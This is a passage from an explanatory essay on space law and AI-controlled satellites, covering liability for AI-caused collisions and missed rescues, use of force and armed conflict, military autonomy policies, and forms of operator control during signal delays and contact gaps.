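Whether Iridium had reason to move depends on what it could have known. The analyst T.S. Kelso found that public tracking data predicted a miss of 584 metres, with an error of several kilometres. With a spread of 3 kilometres and a combined radius of 5 metres, the collision formula given earlier gives a risk of roughly 1 in 730,000. That risk would not have prompted a move at the threshold of 1 in 10,000, which SpaceX gives as the industry standard, but it would have at Starlink's 2026 threshold of 3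 in 10 million.

The Otero family and their home insurer obtained $44,151.22 from NASA after debris from the International Space Station damaged the family's house. *A Defense Attorneys Guide to the Galaxy* (2025) calls this the first space debris claim in US history. The Oteros had to use American law because the Liability Convention does not cover damage to a launching State's own nationals.

### Does AI defeat fault?

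Li argues that AI will make fault even harder to establish. The argument can be set out like this:

1. In space, a launching State pays only if someone was at fault, and fault means falling short of a standard of care.
2. No agreed standard of care exists for onboard AI.
3. Even if one existed, nobody could show that an opaque decision had breached it.
4. So the victim of a collision caused by AI can't recover anything.

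Li doesn't go quite as far as the conclusion, saying only that the fault rule will probably become inadequate. The treaty's history supports the second premise. The negotiators deliberately left fault undefined because collisions seemed unlikely and a debate about standards would have delayed the treaty. On the third premise, Li points out that learned systems can be hard to predict and decipher. If one model analyses the tracking data and another chooses the manoeuvre, an investigator may not know which one went wrong.

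But the lack of a standard isn't specific to AI. The 2009 collision involved no AI, and lawyers still couldn't agree who was at fault. Even if no treaty contains a standard, a tribunal can compare an operator with its peers. The Space Review's *Billiards in space* makes this comparison and gives Iridium a large share of the blame for being less careful than other operators. Mejia-Kaiser (2009), in *Collision Course*, similarly asks whether Iridium was at fault for not using the debris data available to it.

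Comparing an operator's conduct with the industry standard works well in extreme cases. If a satellite does not manoeuvre at a predicted collision risk of 1 in 500, its operator has fallen below that standard, whatever happened inside the network. The comparison works badly when careful operators disagree, as the two thresholds applied to the 2009 data show.

The third premise is mistaken because the Convention refers to the fault of a state or of persons, and a neural network is neither. To establish fault, a claimant therefore has to prove that people were careless when they designed, tested, deployed or supervised the network, not that the network itself decided carelessly. Those people will usually have left test plans, emails and approvals, which a tribunal can judge without understanding the network's weights.

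Standards can also be written in a form that applies to software. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. (This is a rule from American domestic law, and no space tribunal has adopted it.) Suppose a satellite will have 500 encounters in which it ought to give way. Its learned policy, the network that chooses its manoeuvres, fails once in 1,000 encounters, and one failure in 1,000 ends in a collision. The chance of a collision over the satellite's life is then

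$$P = 500 \times \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{2000}$$

If the other satellite is worth €50 million, the expected loss is €25,000, and an operator could reasonably decline to spend €100,000 on a runtime checker that would have prevented the collision. If the debris would also cost other operators €450 million, the expected loss rises to €250,000, and leaving out the checker becomes negligent. So whoever writes the standard has to decide whether an operator owes care only to the owner of the satellite it might hit or to everyone who uses that orbit.

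The damage has to be "due to" the fault, so a claimant who proves that the operator skipped a test must also show that the test would probably have revealed the problem. This may require rerunning the software on the data it had at the time, and the operator holds both the software and the data. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the software failed anyway, the victim gets nothing. This has always been true of unforeseeable failures, but machine-learned software may produce more of them.

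### A collision

Suppose two operators agree that the satellite from State A will give way to the one from State B. A's satellite has a learned policy, which does nothing, and the collision destroys B's satellite. State B could look for fault at four stages:

| Stage | Possible fault | Evidence B would need |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Training penalised propellant use so heavily that the policy learned to wait | Training settings |
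| Testing | No simulated encounter had conflicting tracking data | Test plans and results |
| Deployment | No runtime checker forced a manoeuvre above an agreed risk | A description of the onboard software |
| Supervision | Staff ignored two earlier encounters in which the satellite moved late | Flight records and messages |

State B's best arguments probably concern deployment and supervision, because they don't depend on why the policy waited. Careless design is harder to prove, and if the developer is in another country, State A could reply that it isn't responsible for that developer. Lawyers haven't settled the developer's position under Article VI. B could answer that A's operator was itself at fault for flying a policy it hadn't checked.

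If B succeeds, it can recover the value of the satellite. It may also be able to recover the income the satellite's operator lost, but this is less certain because, according to Li, scholars disagree about indirect damage.

An opaque policy could even save State A money if debris from the collision hits a third country's satellite. Suppose State C loses a €60 million satellite. If C can show that either A or B was at fault, it can demand the full amount from either. A and B then divide the cost according to fault, so a blameless B should pay nothing. But if nobody can establish how much each was at fault, they split the cost equally under the Convention, and B would pay €30 million because A's operator had flown a system that nobody could explain.

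### The ship and the harbour

In the case of the ship in distress, a sailor died after the scheduler prioritised a harbour and a wildfire over the ship. Death counts as damage, and liability is absolute for damage on the surface of the Earth, which includes ships at sea. If the satellite "caused" the death, its launching States would have to pay even if everyone at the company had been careful.

Pedrazzi writes that the Convention was mainly meant to cover physical damage from the impact of a space object, or possibly contamination from an impact. Whether it also covers damage by other means, such as radio waves, is unsettled, but the causal link must be sufficiently direct. If a navigation satellite transmitted a wrong signal that led a ship onto rocks, liability would be disputed, because the signal at least reached the ship. The link between a missing photograph and harm to the sailor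 is much less direct, because the storm created the danger and the satellite only failed to provide help.

The consequences of a broader reading also count against it. A launching State would owe compensation for any death at sea that one of its satellites might have helped to prevent, while a State with no satellites would owe nothing. Governments would therefore have a strong reason not to offer satellite images for rescue.

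Causation would be difficult even in an ordinary court. The ship's chance of a clear image was 0.4. If rescuers with an image would have arrived in time in seven cases out of ten, scheduling the observation would have saved the sailor with a probability of

$$0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$$

Many courts require a claimant to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, so a 28% probability isn't enough. Some legal systems compensate people for losing a chance of survival, which would suit this case better.

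Imaging the harbour causes trouble only if someone objects to being watched. Suppose the harbour's government learns of the image, concludes that a rival is preparing an attack, recalls its ambassador and spends €20 million putting its navy on alert. It would almost certainly recover nothing under the Convention, because a damaged relationship is not death, injury or loss of property, and the government chose to spend the money itself.

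Li, however, states that "moral damages" for injury to a state's dignity or sovereignty would be recoverable, relying on an older account of the treaty negotiations in which various countries appeared to agree. But the Convention's definition of damage is a closed list. On the more natural reading, moral damage might increase an award once there has been physical damage, but a photograph alone cannot support a claim. Canada did argue that Cosmos 954 had violated its sovereignty, but it did so on the separate ground of general principles of international law, and it claimed only the costs of dealing with real debris. The offended government could still demand an apology if the satellite's home state had breached an obligation.

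### Proposals for reform

Li would start by writing standards of care for AI in space and classifying systems by how much control people have over them, with stricter safety requirements for systems under less control. The main difficulty is that an operator could meet every requirement and still fly dangerous software, and would then have a good defence against any claim. Satellites with gaps in contact are also hard to classify. People may be able to override such a satellite for ten minutes and then not for the next hour, so the standard would have to treat it as fully autonomous at least part of the time. Still, this reform is the most practical of those proposed, because governments and industry can write technical standards without amending the treaty, and a claimant could use them as evidence of what a careful operator does.

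A second proposal would widen the term "launching State" to include states that procure or control the AI running a space object, and eventually private companies. This would cover the developer who retrains a collision-avoidance system every month, whom the Convention currently leaves out. Li expects critics to object that treaties don't normally bind companies, and replies that the Law of the Sea already forbids companies to claim parts of the deep seabed.

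A more practical objection is that, under the Convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and a country with many AI developers has little reason to accept. The change could also hurt some victims. Li notes that when a satellite has several launching States, an injured person is more likely to be a national of one of them and so lose protection. Adding the developer's country to the launching States would make this more common.

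Li would also relax absolute liability for damage on the ground. A launching State would remain absolutely liable if its AI had not been properly certified, but otherwise the victim would have to prove a breach of the new standards. Li argues that absolute liability was based on the assumption that states directly controlled their satellites, and that victims can now find out more about what went wrong.

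Neither reason is convincing. The rule was meant for accidents like that of Cosmos 954, which nobody was controlling when it fell on Canada. The claim that victims can now get the evidence they need is also hard to reconcile with the argument that AI decisions are too opaque to prove fault. People on the ground gain little from a particular satellite's autonomy and can't refuse the risk, so it seems fairer to leave the cost of damage with those who chose to launch it. Li accepts, however, that the present rule should stay until certification standards exist.

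Other models would make the operator liable first, instead of the state. The International Institute of Space Law's report partly covers liability and insurance in aviation and shipping, including the HNS Convention on hazardous cargo at sea. Under that convention, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance, and a fund financed by those who receive such cargo pays for damage beyond the limit. If a similar system applied in orbit, a victim would claim from the operator and its insurer without proving fault, and an international fund would pay for damage beyond the operator's limit.

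Each part of this system has a problem of its own:

- **Strict liability.** It charges careful and careless operators alike. In a collision between two working satellites, it would also make each operator pay for the other's loss unless there was some rule about who should have moved, and such a rule brings back most of the argument about fault.
- **Compulsory insurance.** Insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and onboard AI has almost none. Loring says that insurers are already excluding or limiting cover in low Earth orbit because of the risk of collisions.
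- **An international fund.** If contributions depend on the number of satellites, SpaceX will pay for most of it however safe its satellites are. If they depend on risk, somebody has to measure the risk.

The UK Space Agency's *Written ministerial statement on laying the departmental minute*, dated 12 November 2026, says the government will waive operators' third-party liability for certain novel missions launched before the end of 2030, including satellite servicing. The waiver encourages companies to try new technology, but it exposes taxpayers to up to an additional £50 million for any single claim. No one has yet claimed for damage by a UK-licensed space object.

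Other British operators will have variable limits on their liability, which the government intends as a reward for security and sustainability. A regulator could extend this to onboard autonomy by offering a lower limit to an operator that flew a tested runtime checker, although the statement doesn't propose it. This would give operators a financial reason to add safeguards without waiting for a new treaty.

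### Who pays in the end

The law firm E+H explains in *Who Is Liable When Things Go Wrong in Outer Space?* that when a launching State pays a claim, national law will usually let it recover some or all of the money from the operator, and that most licences require operators to carry insurance. The operator may then seek compensation from the company that developed its software, but how much it can recover depends on their contract.

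Suppose a learned policy causes a collision and the launching State pays €100 million. National law lets it recover €60 million from the operator, whose insurance covers everything above the first €1 million. The insurer then pursues the developer, but the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, €2 million. The final cost is divided like this:

| Party | Share of the €100 million |
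|---|---|
| Launching State | €40 million |
| Insurer | €57 million |
| Operator | €1 million |
| Model developer | €2 million |

The figures are invented, but limits of this kind are common in software contracts. The developer pays only 2% of the cost even if its own mistake caused the policy to fail, so it has much less reason to test carefully than its influence over the outcome would justify. The insurer has more to lose and could require tests before covering the satellite. An operator with a strong bargaining position could also ask for a higher limit for faults in updates, since the developer decides when to send them.

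On a shared satellite, liability may also involve the payload host. The host runs the spacecraft, but a customer's software may select what the instruments observe or request that the satellite turn. Space companies often sign waivers in which each agrees to bear its own losses and not sue the others. These waivers prevent long disputes among partners who all knew the risks. But a customer whose payload fails because of the host's software may then have no claim, even if the host was careless. The hosting contract should specify whose software can command the satellite and who pays if those commands damage another customer's payload.

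If a customer's contract promises only reasonable efforts to collect images, the operator may owe it nothing, or at most a refund, when the satellite schedules other work and misses its observation. The rescue service in the ship example would need a contract that gives distress calls priority and specifies a remedy if the satellite fails to prioritise them.

The sailor's family signed none of these contracts, so a waiver between companies neither removes their rights nor gives them any. Insurance alone doesn't solve this, because a victim still has to establish a right to compensation before the insurer pays. Taylor Wessing's *From orbit to courtroom* makes the same point about people harmed by debris.

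In the EU, product liability law might give the family a claim against the firm that wrote the scheduler. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets people claim for death or injury caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A defect in an opaque system can be hard to prove, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

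The family would still struggle, because the scheduler did what its buyer had ordered and so may not have been defective, and because a 28% chance of rescue is far too low to show that a defect probably caused the death. A person on the ground injured by a satellite whose software steered it out of orbit at the wrong time would have a much stronger case. The directive doesn't help the owner of a destroyed commercial satellite, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. To be compensated, the owner would still need proof of fault, a government willing to claim, or insurance bought before the collision.

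## Use of force and armed conflict

A claim for compensation assumes that both governments regard the damage as an accident. If a company's satellite destroys a military one, the government that lost it may suspect an attack, and the two states have to settle whether one has used force against the other. An AI system's prioritisation decisions can also contribute to fighting on the ground, even when everything in orbit works properly, because armed forces rely on satellites to find targets and warn of missiles.

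### Choosing what a commander sees

Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to striking it a "kill chain", and satellites contribute mostly at the beginning. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes Maven, an American military system that started in 2017 to identify objects of interest. Maven now combines data from several sources, tracks targets and recommends which weapons to use against them. This has cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

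A satellite's scheduler fires nothing, but its ranking influences which targets a commander can consider and how much the commander knows about them. Suppose satellites pass over a suspected command post every 90 minutes, and on each pass the scheduler can either check the building again or search for new targets nearby. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and a new image might show that families have moved in. If changes like this happen at random, once every 24 hours on average, the chance that an image *t* hours old is out of date is

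$$P = 1 - e^{-t/24}$$

The chance is 6% for an image 90 minutes old. If the scheduler has prioritised new targets on three passes in a row, the latest image may be almost six hours old, and the chance rises to 22%. The people who set the scheduler's weights decided how old the commander's information was likely to be, though the commander still decides whether to attack and can ask for a fresh image if there is time.

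A scheduler's choice of what to image can also put the satellite at risk. In *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space*, Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asks when American commanders could act against a satellite in self-defence. He finds it unclear whether a satellite that only supplies images for attacks on American forces poses an imminent threat to them. If it does, commanders might jam it, destroy it, or attack its ground station. On a shared satellite, the scheduler might switch from farmland to troop positions because the military customer's request had a higher weight. One side in a war would then have reason to disable a satellite that farmers also rely on for imagery. Simonen (2026) lists the law of self-defence in space, and its limits, among the priorities for clarification.

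### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Missile warning leaves people much less time to think. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites appeared to detect one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a control centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he distrusted the new system. The usual explanation is that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

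Petrov's doubts make sense as a calculation. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given night, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a night without one. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,f}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being genuine. If relations between the two countries are so bad that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, an alarm has about a 50% chance of being genuine. The satellite data could be identical in both cases, because the difference comes from a judgement about politics.

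A classifier's confidence score usually reflects how closely a scene resembles the launches in its training data, not the probability that a launch has taken place. If software passes its classification straight to the next stage, nobody can ask whether an attack is plausible or check another sensor first. Engineers could program some of these checks, for example by requiring confirmation from radar or including an estimate of how likely an attack is. But somebody would have to choose that estimate and update it during a crisis.

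Having a person in the chain is little guarantee that a false alarm will be caught. Petrov said afterwards that he had not been certain that the alarm was false, and another officer might have reported an attack, though the country's leaders would still have decided whether to launch Soviet missiles. Petrov also needed other evidence to check the alarm against. If an early-warning satellite sent down only the words "five launches, high confidence", an officer would have much less reason to doubt it than one who could also see the image and the radar data.

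### When a malfunction counts as force

Moving a satellite can alarm another government even if nobody means any harm. In 2021 China's Tiangong space station had to manoeuvre twice to avoid Starlink satellites. In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025) reports that a Chinese source asked whether SpaceX was deliberately testing how China would react. Ormsbee, who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, points out that software which changes a satellite's orbit within seconds leaves no time for the consultation with other states that Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty may require. He proposes that automated systems consult each other instantly and that operators disclose how far they rely on autonomy.

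Operators could also agree on rules in advance instead of discussing each manoeuvre, as SpaceX does when it divides responsibility by time with another operator. Such agreements are hardest to reach between operators in rival states, whose governments are probably also the most likely to suspect an attack.

Now suppose a company in State A operates a satellite that inspects debris. During a contact gap, its software has several objects to choose from. It mistakes a military satellite belonging to State B for debris, ranks it first and approaches it, and the two collide. Massingham and Stephens explain how State A could find that it has used force:

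1. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other.
2. Under general international law, a private company's use of force counts as the state's only if the state had "effective control" over it.
3. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space, without requiring that kind of control.
4. Read literally, Article VI therefore makes the collision State A's own act.
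5. So if the collision amounts to force, State A has used force against State B, even if nobody in its government knew about the approach.

The test in the second step comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' own violations of the law of war. To be responsible, it would have needed effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. State A did far less for its company, since it only issued a licence.

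Massingham and Stephens call it perverse to apply broad responsibility to the use of force, because a programming error could then draw a state into an armed conflict. Broad responsibility makes sense for compensation because it encourages everyone to be careful.

The fourth step depends on the broad reading of Article VI, which most authors favour. On the narrow reading, State A might be responsible for poor supervision but would not itself have used force.

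The fifth step is also open to dispute. Lawyers disagree about whether an unintended collision can be a use of force. Even if it can, State B may not have the right to strike back. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court distinguished the gravest uses of force, which amount to an "armed attack", from less serious ones. Only an armed attack gives a state the right of self-defence, and an accidental collision with one uncrewed satellite would probably not qualify.

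Article VI makes little difference if the satellite belongs to State A's armed forces, because a state is already responsible for what its armed forces do. The argument over intention remains the same.

### Whether it was a mistake

Massingham and Stephens suggest that the collision might not begin an armed conflict if the satellite's software goes "haywire". In its commentary on the First Geneva Convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers that the law of armed conflict does not apply to situations resulting from a mistake or from an individual acting beyond their authority. The malfunction might fall under this exception, although State A might still be responsible for the collision.

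The exception may be too narrow for State A. Massingham and Stephens would apply it to the use of force as well, but the commentary passage they cite concerns only armed conflict. They also doubt whether State A could always rely on it, and ask where the mistake lies if a state leaves out failsafe protocols or doesn't anticipate that the software might damage somebody else's satellite.

In the collision with State B's satellite, the answer might depend on what people did before launch:

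| Before launch | How convincing "mistake" would be |
|---|---|
| The operator installed and tested a runtime checker that blocks approaches to listed satellites, but radiation disabled it in orbit | Convincing, because people took a sensible precaution and it failed |
| Nobody installed a checker, and the regulator never asked for one | Doubtful, because nobody wanted a collision but people left the risk in place |
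| The operator removed the checker so that the satellite could pass close to State B's satellites | Unconvincing, because the operator wanted the close approach, if not the collision |

If nobody installed a checker, State A was careless, which is different from being hostile, and it would be dangerous to treat the missing safeguard as the start of a war. It would be better for State A to compensate State B and tighten its licences. But if the omission did not weaken the excuse of mistake, a government could license aggressive software, avoid asking what it might do, and call every incident a mistake. The excuse should therefore weaken each time a state repeats the omission.

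The comparison with a person acting beyond their authority also favours states that set limits. A soldier who disobeys an order exceeds a limit that somebody set. The equivalent for a satellite is its pre-set authority, the limits people fix in advance on what an onboard system may do without human approval. If State A's company never programmed a minimum distance from other satellites, the software did not exceed its authority by coming too close.

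State B has to respond long before a court can examine any of this, and it may know only that a foreign satellite approached and hit one of its own. Massingham and Stephens therefore recommend what they call military diplomacy, in which armed forces work out in advance how to interpret each other's intentions and establish safe zones for autonomous systems. Swope mentions the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent, and links it to the need to limit what lower-level commanders could do on their own.

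A safe zone helps only if satellites approach slowly. If a satellite enters a zone of radius *d* and heads straight for its centre at relative speed *v*, the time before contact is

$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

If a safe zone has a radius of 50 kilometres and a satellite approaches its centre at 10 metres per second, State B has 83 minutes to telephone State A. But two satellites in low orbit can cross paths at 10 kilometres per second, which leaves five seconds. Safe zones therefore suit inspection and servicing satellites, which move slowly relative to their targets, but not satellites whose orbits simply cross.

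### Legal review before launch

States can check for missing safeguards before launching a satellite. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Massingham and Stephens think states would be prudent to assess autonomous space systems closely before launch, even if Article 36 doesn't formally require it.

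The weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I often will not apply to AI systems in orbit. A satellite that inspects debris is not a weapon, and the article does not cover a commercial satellite that no armed force is acquiring. An imaging satellite that helps select targets is a harder case because it might count as a means of warfare. A state that wanted to review civilian satellites as well could make the review part of licensing.

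For the debris inspector, reviewers could ask how the software distinguishes debris from a working satellite, how close it may come to an object it can't identify, and what it does if it loses contact during an approach. They could then test the answers in simulation, including cases where the catalogue data is wrong. As with a licence, somebody would also have to decide which software updates require a new review.

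A review can't settle how other governments would regard a malfunction. Massingham and Stephens found no relevant state practice, so the first serious incident may set the precedent. A state that had published its limits and the result of its review before the collision could at least point State B to them.

### National policies on human judgement

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly said in 2022 that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither policy requires a person to approve every shot, and how much human involvement each does require depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

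In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, the president ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. The Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December.

The US military also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the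 department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts may be accurate, since these parts of the doctrine concern future systems and the official was describing current practice.

None of this appears to apply to a satellite that only chooses what to observe. *Decisions without deciders* argues that Directive 3000.09 does not cover what it calls the "allocation layer", the software that distributes bandwidth, images and services when there isn't enough for everyone. This seems right for an ordinary imaging satellite, because it uses no force.

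The planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, will be harder to classify. It is to combine many sensors with interceptors in orbit, and a demonstration is due in 2028. An interceptor is a weapon, so the directive should cover the decision to fire it. It is less clear whether the directive also covers software that chooses which missile the sensors track first, although an interceptor can't hit a missile that no sensor is tracking. The Space Review warns that if sensors and interceptors respond automatically, an adversary has to judge American intentions from a process that even insiders would struggle to reconstruct.

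### The 2026 talks in Geneva

International negotiations use a similarly narrow definition. At a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years working on rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that these weapons can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions.

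States did not agree to make the rules binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "develop".

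Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the autonomous weapons talks a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity. Campaigners were harsher and, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, blamed Russia for most of the obstruction.

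Even a binding treaty based on this definition would not apply to a satellite that only decides what to photograph, because the satellite doesn't engage targets. It might apply if the satellite's detections went straight to a missile battery that fired without human approval, since the satellite and the battery would then form an autonomous weapon, with the satellite as its sensor.

If an officer approves each strike, the same arrangement probably falls outside the definition, even if software makes most of the selection. Suppose the satellite finds 200 vehicles and sends down images of the ten that most resemble missile launchers. The officer can reject any of the ten, but may never learn that the other 190 included a line of near-identical farm trucks. Negotiators could address this by defining what an officer must be able to see before approving a strike, but even the basic terms are in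 dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push for AI has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Authority for autonomous manoeuvres

In April 2025, the US Space Force set out its basic doctrine in Space Force Doctrine Document 1. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* argues that the doctrine defines orbital warfare but does not specify who holds authority when a spacecraft manoeuvres on its own.

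The article describes a hypothetical American early-warning satellite that detects a threatening spacecraft closing in. The satellite has seconds to evade it or defend itself, too little time for an officer to analyse the threat and get approval. The article also cites signal delay, but at that distance the delay matters far less than the time people need. If the satellite acted on its own, it would be unclear who was responsible. The article raises the same problem with Jackal, a spacecraft built by the American company True Anomaly, which could cause a diplomatic crisis if it decided on its own to approach a hostile satellite.

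The article proposes three remedies. Doctrine should define the thresholds beyond which a spacecraft may decide for itself and specify who is responsible if it decides wrongly. Engineers should build these limits into the hardware and software from the start, because adding them later to satellites that cost billions would be difficult. If a spacecraft acts while out of contact, it should record each decision for its commanders to examine afterwards.

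Someone may hold the authority despite the gap in the doctrine. Armed forces often put such permissions in rules of engagement, which set out when commanders may use force without further orders and may be secret. Swope writes in an article for CSIS that senior leaders have traditionally kept authority over counterspace weapons, which are used against satellites, but have reportedly begun to delegate some of it to lower levels. A Space Force officer could learn from secret rules who is responsible, but those rules wouldn't reassure a foreign government that sees an American satellite change course towards one of its own.

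Swope suggests delegating authority according to whether an action can be undone. Lower-level commanders might be allowed to jam a satellite, while only a senior commander could decide to destroy one. The same principle could apply to onboard software, although it fits manoeuvres poorly. A satellite with enough propellant can usually return to its old orbit, but returning doesn't undo the impression its approach made on another state. Software might therefore be allowed to move a satellite away from any object but need a person's approval to move it towards a foreign satellite.

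An adversary who learns hard limits of this kind can exploit them. If an early-warning satellite always retreats when something comes within 50 kilometres, an adversary can drive it out of position without attacking it. Commanders would have to keep some of the limits secret or allow the satellite to hold its position in certain circumstances.

The update of Directive 3000.09 could address part of this, since the president's order mentions operational authorities as well as the chain of command. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans for autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance, but doesn't mention satellites. The project's leaders will coordinate investment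 and test a new way of buying autonomous systems. If their remit extends to spacecraft, they could require suppliers to state which manoeuvres each satellite may make without approval and which officer is responsible for them.

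## Operator control

Operators can control a satellite's software in several ways. They can require approval of each act, so that the software proposes an action but does not carry it out unless a person approves. Under supervision with a veto, the software acts unless a person stops it in time. Under pre-set authority, the software can act without asking as long as it stays within its limits, such as a list of permitted manoeuvres.

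If the radio link is lost, a satellite that needs approval to photograph a ship in distress will wait until contact returns, which may be too late for the crew. If a controller only holds a veto, the satellite carries on and the controller can't stop it. The operator may still describe this satellite as supervised, but unless somebody also set limits, it has more freedom during a contact gap than one under pre-set authority.

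### The European autonomy levels

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common engineering standards for Europe's space agencies and industry. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. The levels describe where the planning happens, not who has to consent, so they match the forms of control only roughly:

| Level | How the mission runs | Form of control | Example |
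|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | People command the satellite in real time | Approval of each act | The ultraviolet camera before it had a scheduler |
| E2 | The satellite carries out a stored plan that people wrote | Approval of the whole list in advance | The same camera with its scheduler |
| E3 | The satellite adapts its operations to events | Narrow pre-set authority | Dynamic Targeting cancelling a cloudy image |
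| E4 | The satellite replans to reach goals | Broad pre-set authority | The scheduler that dropped the ship |

A veto has no level of its own because an operator can add one to any plan while there is a link. The closest requirement in the standard is that operators on the ground can switch each autonomous function on or off. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. An operator can use this switch to stop the satellite from choosing targets at all, but not to reject only the harbour.

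The standard also requires that a mission never need ground controllers to react in less than a set number of hours, which is defined for each mission. A design that is safe only if a controller objects within a minute would therefore fail the requirement. The standard's requirements are selected and adapted for each mission, so an operator could leave this one out, but that would be strange for a satellite that makes its own choices.

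### Signal delay

In the article on military manoeuvres discussed earlier, The Space Review argues that a "massive light-time delay" makes human control of a satellite in geosynchronous orbit physically impossible at the decisive moment. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, and radio signals travel at the speed of light, so a signal takes

$$t = \frac{d}{c} \approx \frac{35{,}800\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}} \approx 0.12\ \text{seconds}$$

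A warning sent down from a satellite and a command sent back up take about 0.24 seconds in total. If officers need ten minutes to analyse the threat and get permission, signal travel time accounts for 0.04% of the delay.

How long a satellite has to react depends mostly on when somebody notices the threat, so it may have longer than the "mere seconds" the article gives it. An object closing at 100 metres per second leaves ten seconds if the satellite detects it at one kilometre, and almost 17 minutes at 100 kilometres. The Aerospace Corporation's *Physics Gets A Vote* (2021) predicts that a real conflict in space would be slow and deliberate, with weapons moved into position beforehand. Better surveillance might therefore do more to keep people in charge than faster software would.

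The Space Review makes a stronger argument about jamming. If an adversary blocks the link, the satellite must act alone or not at all, however short the distance.

Accountability depends on why people were left out. Nobody could be blamed for the absence of human control if physics ruled it out, but somebody could be if the cause was a slow approval procedure or too few ground stations, because people chose the procedure or the budget. Physics is the reason on Mars. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* points out that a signal takes between four and 24 minutes to get there, so a question and its answer can take nearly 50 minutes.

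### Contact gaps and relays

A signal from a satellite in low orbit takes a few thousandths of a second to reach a ground station directly below, but most of the time no station is in range. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) assumes ten minutes of contact in a 96-minute orbit, which leaves 86 minutes without contact. The European Space Agency uses nearly the same figure, ten minutes in 100. Both figures are optimistic for an operator with a single station, because the Earth turns beneath the orbit and the satellite misses the station altogether on some orbits.

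Suppose that a satellite needs a human decision at a random moment. If each orbit lasts *T* and contains one gap of length *G*, the moment falls in the gap with probability *G*/*T*, and the satellite then waits *G*/2 on average. The mean wait is

$$W = \frac{G}{T} \times \frac{G}{2} = \frac{G^2}{2T}$$

An operator can shorten the time a satellite spends out of contact by adding ground stations or using a relay satellite. According to ESA's *Ground segment*, it can take three or four ground stations just to extend a contact from ten minutes to 15. A relay satellite adds much more contact time because, from its high orbit, it has the lower satellite in view for long stretches and is always in view of its own ground station. ESA's *EDRS solves downlink delay* (2015) claims that a single relay in the European Data Relay System (EDRS) can quadruple contact time. NASA has run relays since 1983,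 and its *Tracking and Data Relay Satellite* (2022) says that they raised coverage from 15% of an orbit to more than 95%.

For an orbit of 100 minutes, with all the contact in one block, these figures give:
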